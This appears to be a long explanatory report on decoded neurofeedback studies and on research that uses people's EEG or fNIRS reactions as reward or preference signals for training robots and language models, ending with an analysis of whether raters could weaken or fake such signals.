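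A measured manifold may reflect how the neurons are connected, in which case it is a real limit. But *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* points out that most experiments use simple tasks, which may make brain activity look simpler than it is. A monkey that only moves a cursor to eight targets has no need to produce every pattern its motor cortex can. Sadtler and colleagues likewise declined to say how many dimensions the motor cortex has. A researcher who records people watching a robot make mistakes would probably underestimate the range of patterns those people could produce by daydreaming, doing arithmetic or tensing a leg.

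A simulation supports the idea that connections alone can create the limit. In *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, an artificial network made larger errors after an outside-manifold change than after a within-manifold one. But the within-manifold change didn't disrupt the network at all, whereas the monkeys had to relearn the task, so the simulation only roughly models their learning.

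### Moving the score without the response

A decoder's score can also rise because of activity that has nothing to do with what the researcher wants to detect. Suppose a decoder for errors has the weights (1, 1, 1). Errors raise signals 1 and 2, but the people in the training recordings also tended to get ready to press a button when they saw an error, which raised signal 3, so the decoder gives weight to that signal too. At rest the score is 5 + 5 + 3 = 13. Someone who sees an error without preparing to move gets

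9 + 9 + 3 = 21,

and someone who prepares to move without seeing an error can get

5 + 5 + 11 = 21.

The second person has reached the same score with no response to an error. They may find this easy even if they can't control how their brain responds to errors. The researcher could reduce the problem by also training the decoder on recordings of people who prepare to move for other reasons, so that it learns to ignore signal 3. However, the researcher would have to think of every such activity in advance.

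The manifold also limits only what the brain produces. If electrode 1 sits near a jaw muscle, clenching the jaw might change the recording from (5, 5, 3) to (9, 5, 3). Decoder B, which no mental effort could move, then gives a score of

9 − 5 = 4.

A researcher could detect this by checking how far each recording lies from the plane, because signals 1 and 2 normally differ by only a few tenths. The same check would miss the person who prepares to move, because their recording of (5, 5, 11) lies exactly on the plane.

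## Can brain feedback change people who do not know what is being trained?

The monkeys in the cursor experiments learned to use a new decoder without any explanation of how it worked. Researchers have tried to use the same kind of learning to change people. In *decoded neurofeedback*, they reward trainees for producing a brain pattern that a decoder detects, usually without telling them what the pattern stands for. In small experiments, this has made people like particular faces more or less, changed how confident they felt in their judgements, and weakened their bodies' reactions to animals they feared. Most participants seemed unaware of what the researchers were training, but the tests of awareness were weak, and few independent laboratories have tried to repeat the results.

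### Rewarding a pattern without naming it

Researchers first record a person's brain activity while showing them known stimuli, and fit a decoder to the recordings. Then they ask the person to make a disc on a screen as large as possible. The disc grows when the person's brain activity resembles a target pattern the researchers have chosen.

The first demonstration, *Perceptual learning incepted by decoded fMRI neurofeedback without stimulus presentation* (Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues, 2011), used a decoder that could tell from activity in the early visual cortex which way a striped pattern was tilted. Ten participants then trained on one of the tilts without seeing any stripes. They were told to "somehow regulate activity in the posterior part of the brain", according to The Brains Blog's *Perceptual Learning through Neurofeedback Alone*. After ten days of training, they were better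 at discriminating stripes at the trained tilt, according to a poster by ATR, the Japanese institute that developed the method. The improvement was specific to that tilt, whereas greater motivation or familiarity with the task should have helped with all of them.

The review *Current Status of Neurofeedback for Post-traumatic Stress Disorder* describes a decoded-neurofeedback procedure aimed at the brain's response to angry faces. It also gives a short practice schedule of 165 trials a day for three days. Participants spend only six seconds of each trial trying to change their brain activity, for a total of about 50 minutes.

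It is not obvious how anyone could learn from this feedback, because it arrives several seconds late and reduces activity at what may be more than a hundred points in the brain to the size of one disc. Shibata, Sasaki and colleagues took up this question in *Response to Comment on "Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation"*, which replied to a published comment on the 2011 paper. The monkey experiments suggest one answer. The target is a pattern that the person's brain already produces when they look at stripes, and their spontaneous activity probably moves closer to it and further away by chance. The reward only has to make some of these chance movements more common.

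### Making faces more or less likeable

In *Differential Activation Patterns in the Same Brain Region Led to Opposite Emotional States*, Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues (2016) used the method to change people's preferences. Participants rated 400 faces from 1 to 10, then rated faces again in the scanner. The researchers built a decoder that estimated these ratings from activity in the cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of each half of the brain.

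During three days of training, participants saw faces that they had rated as neutral. After each face, they had a few seconds to make the disc as large as possible, and a larger disc earned them more money. The researchers randomly assigned 12 people to a group in which the disc grew when the decoder's estimate was high, and 12 to a group in which it grew when the estimate was low. Both groups had identical instructions. Suppose, with invented formulas, that r is the estimated rating and the size of the disc, as a share of its maximum, is

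r / 10

in the first group and

(11 − r) / 10

in the second. An estimate of 8 would then give the first group a disc at 80 percent of its maximum size and the second group a disc at 30 percent.

The first group came to like the 15 training faces more, and the second group came to like them less. Neither group changed its ratings of 15 other neutral faces that had not appeared during training. Six more people saw the same images without feedback, and their ratings did not change reliably, so familiarity is unlikely to explain the result. The money is also unlikely to explain it, because the two groups earned similar amounts and one of them liked the faces less afterwards.

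The reported statistics give an idea of how consistent the changes were. Dividing each t statistic by the square root of the group size gives the average change in standard deviations of the individual changes:

4.78 / √12 ≈ 1.4

for the group trained upwards and

3.31 / √12 ≈ 0.96

for the group trained downwards. These are large effects, though they measure how uniformly people changed and not how many points their ratings moved. People whose cingulate activity shifted further during training also changed their ratings more. This correlation was 0.78 across both groups, but some of it simply reflects the difference between them. It fell to 0.57 when the researchers removed that difference, and with 24 people the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

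The face experiment shows almost nothing about how long the change in preference lasts, because the final ratings came 20 minutes after training ended. Amano and colleagues (2016) trained people to produce the brain pattern for red while they looked at colourless vertical stripes. They became more likely to see the stripes as reddish, and the effect was still present three to five months later. This makes a lasting change in preference more plausible, but changes in colour perception and in preference may not last equally well. The face experiment used only faces that participants had felt neutral about, so it doesn't show that feedback can overturn a strong preference.

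### Changing confidence without changing accuracy

In *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance* (2016), Cortese, Amano and colleagues asked people to judge whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right and to rate their confidence from 1 to 4. The researchers decoded confidence from activity in the frontal and parietal cortex. Ten of the 17 people who completed this stage went on to training. Some of the rest dropped out, and the researchers excluded others because the decoder did not work well enough for them.

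Each person trained for two days towards high confidence and two days towards low confidence, a week apart, with half starting in each direction. Confidence moved the intended way in 16 of 20 cases, a result that coin tosses would match or beat only about 0.6 percent of the time. Accuracy did not change. Training upwards raised confidence by about 0.4 points in the first week. Training downwards had a weaker effect. It lowered confidence in seven of ten people, which coin tosses would match or beat about 17 percent of the time.

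The first week's change persisted almost completely until the second week, when training had only about 39 percent as much effect. Cortese and colleagues multiplied each person's second-week change by about 2.6 to correct for this. After the correction, the decrease in confidence was just statistically significant (p = 0.047) on a one-sided test, which looks for a change in only one direction. The usual two-sided test would have given about 0.09. An analysis of all four time points showed more clearly that confidence depended on the order of training, so the evidence that training changed confidence is stronger than the evidence that it lowered it.

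### Weaker fear responses, unchanged fear

Decoded neurofeedback can also change skin conductance, a signal that people in polygraph experiments distorted on purpose. In *Towards an unconscious neural reinforcement intervention for common fears*, Taschereau-Dumouchel, Cortese and colleagues (2018) trained 17 people who strongly feared at least two kinds of animal but had no diagnosed phobia. A computer randomly chose one of the animals as the target and kept the other as a comparison. For five days, participants earned money whenever activity in their visual areas resembled the pattern for the target animal. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which animal was the target.

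The researchers wanted a treatment that would not require frightened people to look at spiders or snakes, so they built each person's decoder from recordings of 29 other people. Everyone viewed 3,600 pictures from 40 categories. Software used 39 of the categories to learn how one person's brain patterns corresponded to everyone else's, then predicted that person's pattern for the remaining category. Decoders built with this technique, called *hyperalignment*, averaged 82 percent accuracy, compared with 72 percent for decoders built from a person's own recordings.

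After training, participants' skin conductance response to the target animal fell by 0.55 standard deviations. The response of the amygdala, a region involved in reacting to threats, fell by 0.62. Neither response to the comparison animal changed reliably. However, participants did not report feeling less afraid. The researchers note that the effects on the body were about as large as those of exposure therapy, in which patients gradually face what they fear, but this comparison may make the method look better than it is because patients want to feel less afraid.

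*A double-blind trial of decoded neurofeedback intervention for specific phobias* (Cushing, Lau and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on people with at least two diagnosed animal phobias. The researchers preregistered their predictions, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. They planned to analyse 30 people but had only 18, because the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted recruitment and their funding ran out. Participants had one, three or five days of training.

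As predicted, the amygdala response fell more for the target animal (0.60 units) than for the comparison animal (0.43 units; p = 0.033). Participants again reported no change in fear. Because the comparison response also fell, most of the decline may have come from something other than the feedback, such as getting used to the pictures or the scanner. The target response also started slightly higher, which left it more room to fall, and the two responses did not differ reliably after training.

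The trial had no separate placebo group and no follow-up. The researchers couldn't test their prediction about skin conductance because the nine people with complete recordings showed no reliable response to the animals they feared, even before training. Participants were also slower to judge whether a pictured animal would fit in their hand when it was one they feared. This slowing seemed to decrease more for the target animal, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The trial modestly supports the claim that training can affect automatic reactions, but it provides no evidence that training reduces the fear people feel.

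### Training people who do not know they are training

People in these experiments were trying to make a disc grow. Ramot, Grossman and colleagues (2016) removed even that goal in *Covert neurofeedback without awareness shapes cortical network spontaneous connectivity*. They told 16 people that the study was mapping the brain's response to rewards. Participants lay in the dark with their eyes closed and heard pleasant and unpleasant sounds. Each pleasant sound earned them money and each unpleasant one cost them money, and they pressed a different button for each type.

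The sounds depended on whether a visual region that responds strongly to faces was more active than one that responds strongly to places. Half of the possible assignments rewarded the face region and the other half the place region. This was *covert neurofeedback* but not decoded neurofeedback, because the software compared the overall activity of the two regions and did not use a decoder trained on detailed patterns. Participants received 50 minutes of feedback on each of five days.

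Ten of the 16 people produced more rewarded than punished activity overall. Ramot and colleagues acknowledge that this number isn't statistically significant by itself, since at least ten of 16 people would do this by chance about 23 percent of the time. Performance also did not improve reliably from day to day. The main evidence of learning comes from rest periods without sounds, when the ten successful people's brain activity favoured the rewarded region more after each day's training than before it. The other six people did not show this change.

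This comparison has a weakness, because brain activity drifts slowly. Activity that happened to favour the rewarded region during training might continue to do so for the next few minutes, even without learning. Ramot and colleagues argue that drift should have produced a similar link in the unsuccessful group, but six people are too few to settle this. They also switched the rewarded region for six participants on the fourth day. Among the four of these who were successful overall, success fell but did not simply reverse, which is some evidence against a fixed preference for one region.

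An analysis of all 16 people found small changes in how the place region's activity related to activity in the rest of the brain. The Weizmann Institute's *Learning without One's Knowledge* describes the induced changes as "very mild and transient". A later experiment, *Direct modulation of aberrant brain network connectivity through real-time NeuroFeedback*, used covert feedback to train connections between brain regions in people with autism, and reported longer-lasting changes that a control group did not show.

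### Did participants really not know?

Researchers usually tested awareness by interviewing participants after training, then asking them to guess what the target had been.

| Experiment | What participants knew about the training | What they guessed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face preference | They should enlarge a disc using brain activity | Whether they trained towards higher or lower preference | About chance |
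| Confidence | They should enlarge a disc using brain activity | Whether high or low confidence came first | 5 right, 4 wrong |
| Fear, 2018 | They should enlarge a disc using brain activity | Which of two feared animals was the target | 47 percent right |
| Phobia, 2024 | It was meant to treat phobias | Which phobia was the target | Not reliably right |
| Covert neurofeedback | Nothing, since they thought they were in a study of reward | Which of five functions the rewarded region had | About chance |

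When so few people guess, a result near chance is weak evidence that they didn't know the target. In the confidence experiment, at least eight of the nine people who answered would have needed to be right for the result to be clearly better than guessing. If each person had known enough to be right 70 percent of the time, only about one in five such experiments would have reached that number. In the 2018 fear experiment, eight correct answers from 17 people are compatible with a true success rate from about 23 to 72 percent. These tests can rule out that nearly everyone knew the target, but not that several people did or that many had a useful hunch.

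The question participants are asked matters as well as the number of participants. In 1994, the psychologists David Shanks and Mark St. John argued that a test of unconscious learning must ask about the knowledge that could have produced the learning, and must be sensitive enough to detect it. Someone in the face experiment could have enlarged the disc by imagining a pleasant conversation with the person pictured, without thinking about the cingulate cortex or a preference score. They would have used a conscious strategy that changed their opinion of the face, even though they didn't know the purpose of the training.

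The face experiment guarded against this better than most studies. The researchers asked participants what they had tried, explained how the disc worked, and only then asked them to guess their group. A person who had been imagining pleasant conversations should have guessed correctly. Still, people may forget a thought that briefly seemed to work two days earlier.

Cushing and colleagues reduced that problem by recording participants' strategies at the end of every training session. People reported strategies such as thinking about friends, imagining sports, doing mental arithmetic and focusing on their breathing. Nobody reported thinking about either phobia, and participants said that strategies that seemed to work often failed later. This makes a shared deliberate strategy unlikely, though people may not notice or report every passing image. In the covert experiment, 11 people thought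 the sounds were random, four thought they might depend on their mood or button presses, and one suspected neurofeedback.

The method's developers have a good reply to the claim that expectations caused the effects. They argue in *Toward a comprehensive understanding of the neural mechanisms of decoded neurofeedback* (Shibata, Lisi and colleagues, 2018) that hiding the target and rewarding detailed patterns make placebo effects and bodily artefacts less likely explanations than in ordinary fMRI neurofeedback. The face experiment supports them, because expecting an improvement can't easily make one group like faces more and another like them less when both have the same instructions. The groups also did not differ in average cingulate activity, though they might have if one group had changed their breathing. But this design can't rule out different private strategies, because the feedback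 itself could have led each group to a different way of thinking.

### Who has repeated the results?

The method's developers acknowledge that only a few research groups have been able to run such experiments (Cortese, Tanaka and colleagues, *The DecNef collection, fMRI data from closed-loop decoded neurofeedback experiments*, 2021). Mitsuo Kawato of ATR co-authored the studies of sight, faces, confidence and fear, including the 2024 phobia trial. The two fear papers disclose that he is an inventor of patents related to the method. Ramot's group is more independent, but its experiment used a different kind of feedback and didn't test whether preferences or behaviour changed.

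The samples are small, but not unusually so for neurofeedback, since studies of all kinds of neurofeedback averaged about 16 participants in the meta-analysis by Galang and colleagues. Small samples make it easier for chance to produce an apparently large effect, especially when researchers can choose among brain regions, exclusion rules and analyses. Shibata and colleagues chose the cingulate cortex after comparing seven regions in a pilot study of three people. Because they chose it before the main experiment, they could not pick the region based on the final results, but such a small pilot can't show that the cingulate cortex was the best target.

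The developers have shared data from several experiments, which helps outsiders check their work. *Whole-brain causal connectivity during decoded neurofeedback*, a 2024 study, pooled five of these experiments to examine how brain regions influenced one another during training. It describes the method as proven but says that little is understood about its mechanisms or the differences between people who learn and people who struggle. The study is not an independent test of whether training changes preferences or fears, because it reused existing experiments and focused on connections within the brain.

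In *DecNefLab*, Olza, Santana and Soto (2025), an outside group, identify variable learning, indirect measures of progress and high costs as obstacles to research on decoded neurofeedback. They propose using simulations to study when training succeeds or fails before testing it on people. Simulations could help researchers choose a better procedure, but they can't show whether a person's opinion of a face changes. The 2024 phobia trial was a preregistered test of the effect on fear responses, but there appears to be no comparable replication for preferences. The direct evidence that decoded neurofeedback can raise or lower a preference still comes from 24 trained people, tested 20 minutes after their last session.

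## How are brain signals used to train AI systems?

Several research groups now use decoded brain signals to reward a machine, much as decoded neurofeedback uses them to reward the person in the scanner. A person watches a robot or reads a text, and their decoded response helps determine what the machine learns. Most of these groups have used recordings made beforehand, so the people who supplied the feedback never saw its effect on the machine. The reported gains range from none to large, and it is often unclear how much came from a person's judgement.

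### From a brain response to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards the actions that earn more reward. A *sparse* reward arrives only at rare events, such as a robot arm putting a can in the right place. An arm that starts by moving at random may almost never do this, so it has little to learn from. A *dense* reward scores every step, but engineers must write a rule that defines a good step. Neural feedback is meant to provide frequent scores without such a rule.

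With ErrPs, the process has five steps:

1. *Calibration.* Researchers record EEG while people watch correct and incorrect actions, and fit a decoder to the labelled recordings.
2. *Observation.* The agent acts while the rater watches.
3. *Decoding.* The decoder takes a short stretch of EEG from after the action and estimates the probability, p, that the rater saw an error.
4. *Reward.* Software converts p into a number and adds it to the reward for the task itself.
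5. *Learning.* The agent adjusts its behaviour to earn more of the combined reward.

Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, combined the two rewards like this:

total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − p).

The weight α sets how much the decoder's output counts. Suppose α is 0.3 and the decoder puts the probability of an error at 0.9. The neural part of the reward is then

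0.3 × (0.5 − 0.9) = −0.12,

a small penalty. A probability of 0.2 gives a bonus of 0.09, and a probability of 0.5, when the decoder can't tell, gives nothing.

Even a small weight can have a large effect, because the neural reward arrives at every step and the task reward is rare. In a hypothetical case, finishing the task earns 1 point, and the arm can move so cautiously that p stays at 0.4. With a weight of 0.3, it earns 0.03 points a step, or 3 points over 100 steps, without ever finishing. If the weight is too high, the agent may learn to avoid movements that look wrong instead of completing the task.

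Decoder errors also matter more when the agent rarely makes mistakes. Suppose an agent makes 10 mistakes in 100 actions, and a decoder correctly identifies 80 percent of the mistakes and 80 percent of the correct actions. The decoder flags 8 of the mistakes, but it also flags 18 of the 90 correct actions, so more than two-thirds of its flags are false alarms. The agent can still learn from these flags because it is penalized more often for mistakes than for correct actions, but it needs many examples.

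### A robot arm trained on replayed EEG

In Kim and colleagues' first experiment, the simulated arm had to pick up a can and carry it past obstacles. The replayed EEG came from 12 people who had watched a robot make mistakes, and the decoder was right about 70 to 90 percent of the time for most of them. Late in training, the arm succeeded in 0 percent of its attempts with the sparse reward, 39 percent with the neural reward added, and 54 percent with a hand-written dense reward.

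The second experiment, with Jang, used EEG from the same 12 people and tried five weights. The table shows the average success rate for each weight, with the spread as Kim and colleagues reported it.

| Weight of the neural reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (sparse reward only) | 0.22 ± 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 |

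The spreads are larger than most of the averages. If they are standard deviations, as is usual, they are close to the largest possible. A success rate can't go below 0 or above 1, so an average of 0.22 allows a standard deviation of at most

√(0.22 × 0.78) ≈ 0.41.

The average success rate of 0.37 must therefore combine tests in which the arm succeeded nearly every time with tests in which it almost never did.

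The rise from 0.22 to 0.37 could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues don't state how many independent training runs each figure is based on, and the standard error depends on that number. With five runs per weight, the difference of 0.15 would have a standard error of about 0.26, so it would be very weak evidence of a real effect. With 60 runs per weight, the standard error would be about 0.08, and the difference would be borderline statistically significant. The researchers also picked the best of five weights after seeing the results, which tends to make that weight look better than it is.

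Kim and colleagues then used the weight of 0.3 with each of the 12 people's decoders, repeating each experiment five times. The arm learned faster than with the sparse reward for nearly all the decoders, which makes a real benefit more likely. The best weight is much less certain. In the first experiment, the highest of the three weights, 0.7, worked best, but in the second, a weight of 0.5 was already worse than no neural reward. They suggest that high weights amplify the decoder's noise and make the arm too cautious. The arm did have its lowest average number of collisions at 0.5, though the spread was again very large (1.86 ± 15.17).

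A more basic problem is that the 12 people had watched a different robot, so their EEG contained reactions to its mistakes, not to anything the simulated arm did. Neither paper explains how the researchers chose which recording to play after each movement. For the feedback to be useful, they would have had to play "error" recordings after bad movements and "no error" recordings after good ones, which requires a rule that already separates good movements from bad. In that case, the experiments show that an arm can learn from a score as noisy as a typical ErrP decoder's, but not that a person's reactions gave it information the researchers lacked.

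### Watching three agents fail

In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2026) used fNIRS, with sensors in a headband over the prefrontal cortex, to record 25 participants' reactions to the agents they were watching. The tasks were moving a cube with a robot arm, landing a spacecraft on the moon and playing the game Flappy Bird. In some sessions, participants only watched. The agent started out well, and at a random point a script made it perform badly for the rest of the attempt. In other sessions, participants controlled the agent with a keyboard or game controller.

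The researchers then trained decoders to distinguish good performance from poor. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is high when a decoder detects most of the target cases with few false alarms. The average score was 0.67, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Distinguishing good, mediocre and very bad performance was harder, with an average of 0.46, compared with 0.33 for guessing.

These decoders were trained on other data from the same people they were tested on. When Santaniello and colleagues tested them on someone new, the scores for distinguishing good from poor performance fell to between 0.44 and 0.54, about chance. Adding a fifth of the new person's data to the training raised the scores to between 0.52 and 0.57. A rater would therefore need a substantial calibration session, and even then the decoder might do barely better than chance.

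The higher scores may be somewhat inflated. The researchers cut the recordings into windows, generally 5 to 7 seconds long, that started only 1 or 2 seconds apart, so neighbouring windows shared most of their signal. Unless the researchers kept neighbouring windows on the same side of the split between training and test data, a decoder could score well partly because it had trained on almost the same stretch of recording. Participants also described watching the spacecraft and Flappy Bird as "boring", so attention is another problem for this kind of feedback.

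No agent learned from the signals in that experiment. A follow-up published in July 2026, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues' *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior*, used the robot recordings of 21 people to train a simulated arm. The researchers tried adding the decoder's output in three places:

- the reward;
- the *Q-value*, which is the agent's estimate of how much reward an action will eventually lead to;
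- the priority of each recorded example, which determines how often the agent learns from it.

Adding the decoder's output to the reward made little or no difference. Using it to change the priorities helped modestly, and using it to change the Q-values helped most. When Santaniello and colleagues deliberately corrupted the output, the benefit from changing the Q-values shrank, which suggests that the output did carry useful information. The signal only helped early in training, before the arm had learned much of the task. They averaged each result over five training runs, so small differences between the methods could be due to chance.

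In both fNIRS studies, the decoder learned to predict how well the agent performed compared with near-optimal computer policies, not what the viewer thought of the performance. The researchers acknowledge that these may differ. For example, a viewer might dislike an efficient movement that passes too close to a glass, but the decoder would learn to classify their reaction as approval. This limits what such a system could teach an agent about human preferences, and learning those preferences is the main reason to use human feedback.

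### Inferring preferences from readers

Researchers usually train language models on comparisons between texts instead of a reward for each movement. In *Cognitive Feedback*, Harada and Oseki (2025) tried to get these comparisons from EEG recorded while people read. The recordings came from an existing dataset in which 12 people read roughly 400 sentences from film reviews and judged whether each was positive, negative or neutral.

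The researchers paired positive sentences with neutral or negative ones and treated the positive one as preferred. Their decoder, built on the language model Llama 3, took in both the words and the reader's EEG and gave each sentence a score, s. Training minimised

log(1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂))),

where s₁ is the score of the preferred sentence and s₂ that of the other. This penalty is about 0.13 if the preferred sentence is 2 points ahead, 0.69 if the two are level and 2.13 if it is 2 points behind, so the decoder learns to rank the preferred sentence higher.

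The decoder picked the right sentence in 79.3 percent of pairs when it used the words alone. Adding EEG raised this to 82.9 percent, while adding random noise lowered it to 75.4 percent. The EEG seems to have helped, but most of the decoder's accuracy came from the text. The decoder was also predicting the tone of the sentences, and none of the readers had compared two sentences or said which they preferred.

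Harada and Oseki then used the decoder's choices to train GPT-2-large, a small, old language model, to write more positive film reviews. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred texts more likely and rejected texts less likely, relative to the original model. The trained model wrote more positive reviews than the original and did about as well as a model trained on explicit human ratings. A model trained on the text-only decoder's choices also performed similarly, so the result is weak evidence that EEG improved the finished model. This comparison used 506 pairs made from only 47 sentences.

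*VLFEEDBACK-EEG*, a dataset from 2026, is closer to ordinary preference training. Researchers recorded the EEG of twenty-one people as they compared pairs of answers from AI systems that handle both images and text. They then combined the EEG with existing *reward models*, which predict the answers people will prefer. The combination did no better than the reward models alone, although real EEG consistently worked better than noise, possibly because the EEG reflects preferences that the reward models can already predict from the answers. EEG might be more useful where people disagree, since a model given only the answer has no information about whose opinion it is predicting. The participants had to compare the answers deliberately, so this design doesn't show that EEG can spare raters the work of judging.

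### Systems that respond while people watch

Zander and colleagues built an early live system in 2016. People watched a cursor jump around a grid, at first at random. A decoder estimated from their EEG whether each jump had gone the way they wanted, and the software made the approved directions more likely. The cursor reached its target sooner than it would have by moving at random, although the participants did not know they were influencing it.

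Gehrke, Koselevs and colleagues (2025), in *Neuroadaptive Haptics*, used a reinforcement learning agent to adjust what people felt when they touched objects in virtual reality. The agent learned from either participants' explicit ratings or their decoded EEG, and performed comparably with both. The decoder's average F1 score was 0.8. The comparison is more direct than in the robot experiments because the people who supplied the signals also felt the results. But finding no clear difference doesn't prove that the two kinds of feedback are equally good, and adjusting a sensation is a much simpler problem than training a robot or a language model.

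Live feedback can also change what a system does without changing the underlying model. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, recorded EEG from ten people as each judged 130 AI-generated images. Their best decoder distinguished satisfied from unsatisfied reactions with 81 percent accuracy. In the live version, the system rewrites the prompt and generates a new image whenever the decoder estimates that the viewer is probably unsatisfied. Zhang and colleagues report that this increased average user satisfaction.

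The 81 percent accuracy probably depends on favourable conditions. The researchers discarded trials in which people rated an image differently the second time, which removed many of the hardest cases. They also used EEG from a fixed period before each person pressed a button, but the system is intended for people with speech or movement impairments, some of whom couldn't press a button to mark the right moment.

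In the most interactive example, *Augmenting Human Performance with an XR Agent Learning from Online Behavior* (August 2026), Li, He and colleagues built an assistant for a virtual-reality shooting game with more ships than a player can handle. The assistant estimates the probability that each ship is an enemy. It updates the estimate when the player shoots the ship, or when the player's EEG just after they look at it resembles their response to a target. During the game, it learns how reliable each kind of evidence is, and it draws lines pointing the player towards likely enemies.

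During some games, the researchers changed what the enemies looked like without telling the player. An assistant that used shots and EEG recovered 14.7 seconds faster, on average, than one that used shots alone. In another of Li and colleagues' studies, players with the combined assistant hit more targets as the session went on, a gain of 0.031 a second, or about two a minute. The researchers treat this as a sign that players learned to use the guidance. The player and the assistant were adapting at the same time, as they might if neural feedback were used to train an AI system over months.

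The table compares how the experiments used brain signals and whether people could have noticed an effect.

| Experiment | When researchers recorded the signals | Could people see or feel the system respond to their signals? | What the signals changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, both robot-arm experiments | Beforehand, for another project | No | The agent's reward |
| Santaniello and colleagues, three agents | During scripted or player-controlled behaviour | No | Nothing, since no agent learned |
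| Santaniello and colleagues, follow-up | Beforehand | No | The reward, Q-values and priorities |
| Harada and Oseki | Beforehand, for another project | No | The preferences used to train a language model |
| *VLFEEDBACK-EEG* | While people compared existing answers | No | Predictions of which answer people prefer |
| Zander and colleagues | Live | Yes, but they did not know the cause | The cursor's choice of direction |
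| Gehrke and colleagues | Live | Yes | The agent's choice of touch feedback |
| Zhang and colleagues | Beforehand for the decoder, live for the interface | Yes, in the live version | Whether the system made a new image |
| Li and colleagues | Live, after a calibration task | Yes | The assistant's guidance |

### The claim that the signals are involuntary

These experiments were designed to test whether a decoder could read people's reactions and whether a machine could use them. The researchers weren't testing whether people could fake the signal, so they had no reason to recruit dishonest raters.

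Kim and colleagues state that ErrPs are "automatically and involuntarily generated", but give no citation or experiment for this. The sentence before it cites research linking ErrPs to people's judgements of an agent's behaviour, but a signal can reflect someone's judgement and still be open to manipulation. The recordings they used show that ErrPs can arise when nobody is trying to produce one, which supports "involuntarily" only in the sense of "unintentionally".

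The other researchers mostly describe their signals as "implicit" or "passive" and emphasise practical advantages. Harada and Oseki want to spare people the work of labelling texts, while Santaniello and colleagues want feedback that needs little instruction or mental effort.

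## Could human raters fake the brain signals that train an AI system?

None of the AI experiments asked raters to mislead the decoder, so the evidence is indirect and comes mainly from research on lie detection, emotion and how the brain responds to feedback. It suggests that raters could easily weaken the signal by paying less attention. Reversing the signal, so that the system learns the opposite of what the rater thinks, is probably harder, but it might not require direct control over the brain response.

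### How automatic is the response to an error?

*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) argues that ErrPs are better than manual labels and so basic to human cognition that engineers can use them "without worrying about individual differences based on learned behavior". *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) repeats Kim and colleagues' statement that people generate ErrPs involuntarily.

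But the size of the response depends on the person's state of mind. An ErrP usually contains a negative wave followed by a positive one. According to the review *Errare machinale est*, the negative wave varies from person to person, and with how important the error is to the task and whether the person is aware of it. *Processing of performance errors predicts memory formation* notes that bad news produces a smaller negative wave when people expect it, while surprising events produce a larger P300. A rater who has watched a robot fail all morning may therefore respond less to its next failure, and the decoder might classify a good but unfamiliar movement as a mistake.

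Raters also produce a weaker signal than people who make the errors themselves. *Beyond passive observation* reports that brain responses to other people's errors appear at a similar location on the scalp but are smaller and later.

*Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control* (Yasuhara and Nambu, 2025) cites several studies in which the negative wave shrank as attention declined or mental load increased. In the paper's own experiment, 25 people tried to move a cursor by imagining hand movements while they held a board level. The cursor went the wrong way in 30 percent of trials, whatever their EEG showed. Adding a light or heavy ball to the board did not reliably change the average error-related potential. However, the decoder's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on errors and correct movements, fell from 67.6 percent without a ball to 60.7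 percent when the researchers applied the same decoder to people balancing the heavy ball. A busy rater could therefore make single responses harder to decode even if their average response looked normal.

### What happens when people try to change it?

The experiment closest to asking raters to fake an ErrP used fMRI. Shane and Weywadt (2014), in *Voluntary Modulation of Anterior Cingulate Response to Negative Feedback*, had 18 people press a button when they thought one second had passed. A plus sign meant they were accurate, a minus sign meant they were not, and a question mark gave no information. After two ordinary runs, the researchers asked participants to increase their brain's response to every minus sign in some runs and decrease it in others, without suggesting how.

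Participants were able to increase activity in the anterior cingulate and nearby medial frontal cortex, which researchers consider the likely source of the EEG response to negative feedback. When they tried to decrease it, there was only a trend towards a decrease in the anterior cingulate, and activity in the neighbouring region rose slightly, perhaps because trying to control a response takes effort. Participants also changed their next time estimate more in the "increase" runs, so they may have taken the negative feedback more seriously. The sample was small, the ordinary runs always came first, and the feedback was about the participants' own performance. Still, the result is evidence that some people can alter this kind of response.

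A person can also weaken their error response unintentionally. *Suppression (but Not Reappraisal) Impairs Subsequent Error Detection* compared people who had suppressed their emotions, people who had reinterpreted what they saw (reappraisal), and a control group. In a later task, the negative wave after an error averaged −1.93 microvolts in the suppression group, −5.61 in the reappraisal group and −6.26 in the control group. The response was still larger for errors than for correct answers in every group, so suppression reduced the signal without removing it.

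Changing the signal in a chosen direction is harder. In the preprint *Emotion regulation or dual task?*, Sambuco, Versace and colleagues (2026) showed 107 people pleasant and unpleasant pictures and asked them to view each one normally or use reappraisal to enhance or suppress their emotional response. Participants rated the intensity of their emotion from 1 to 7. The researchers also measured the late positive potential, an ERP related to the P300 that is larger for emotional pictures than for neutral ones.

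| Picture and measure | Enhance | View normally | Suppress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant, rated intensity | 4.95 | 4.60 | 4.27 |
| Unpleasant, rated intensity | 5.38 | 5.10 | 4.79 |
| Brain response, compared with normal viewing | Smaller | Normal | Smaller |

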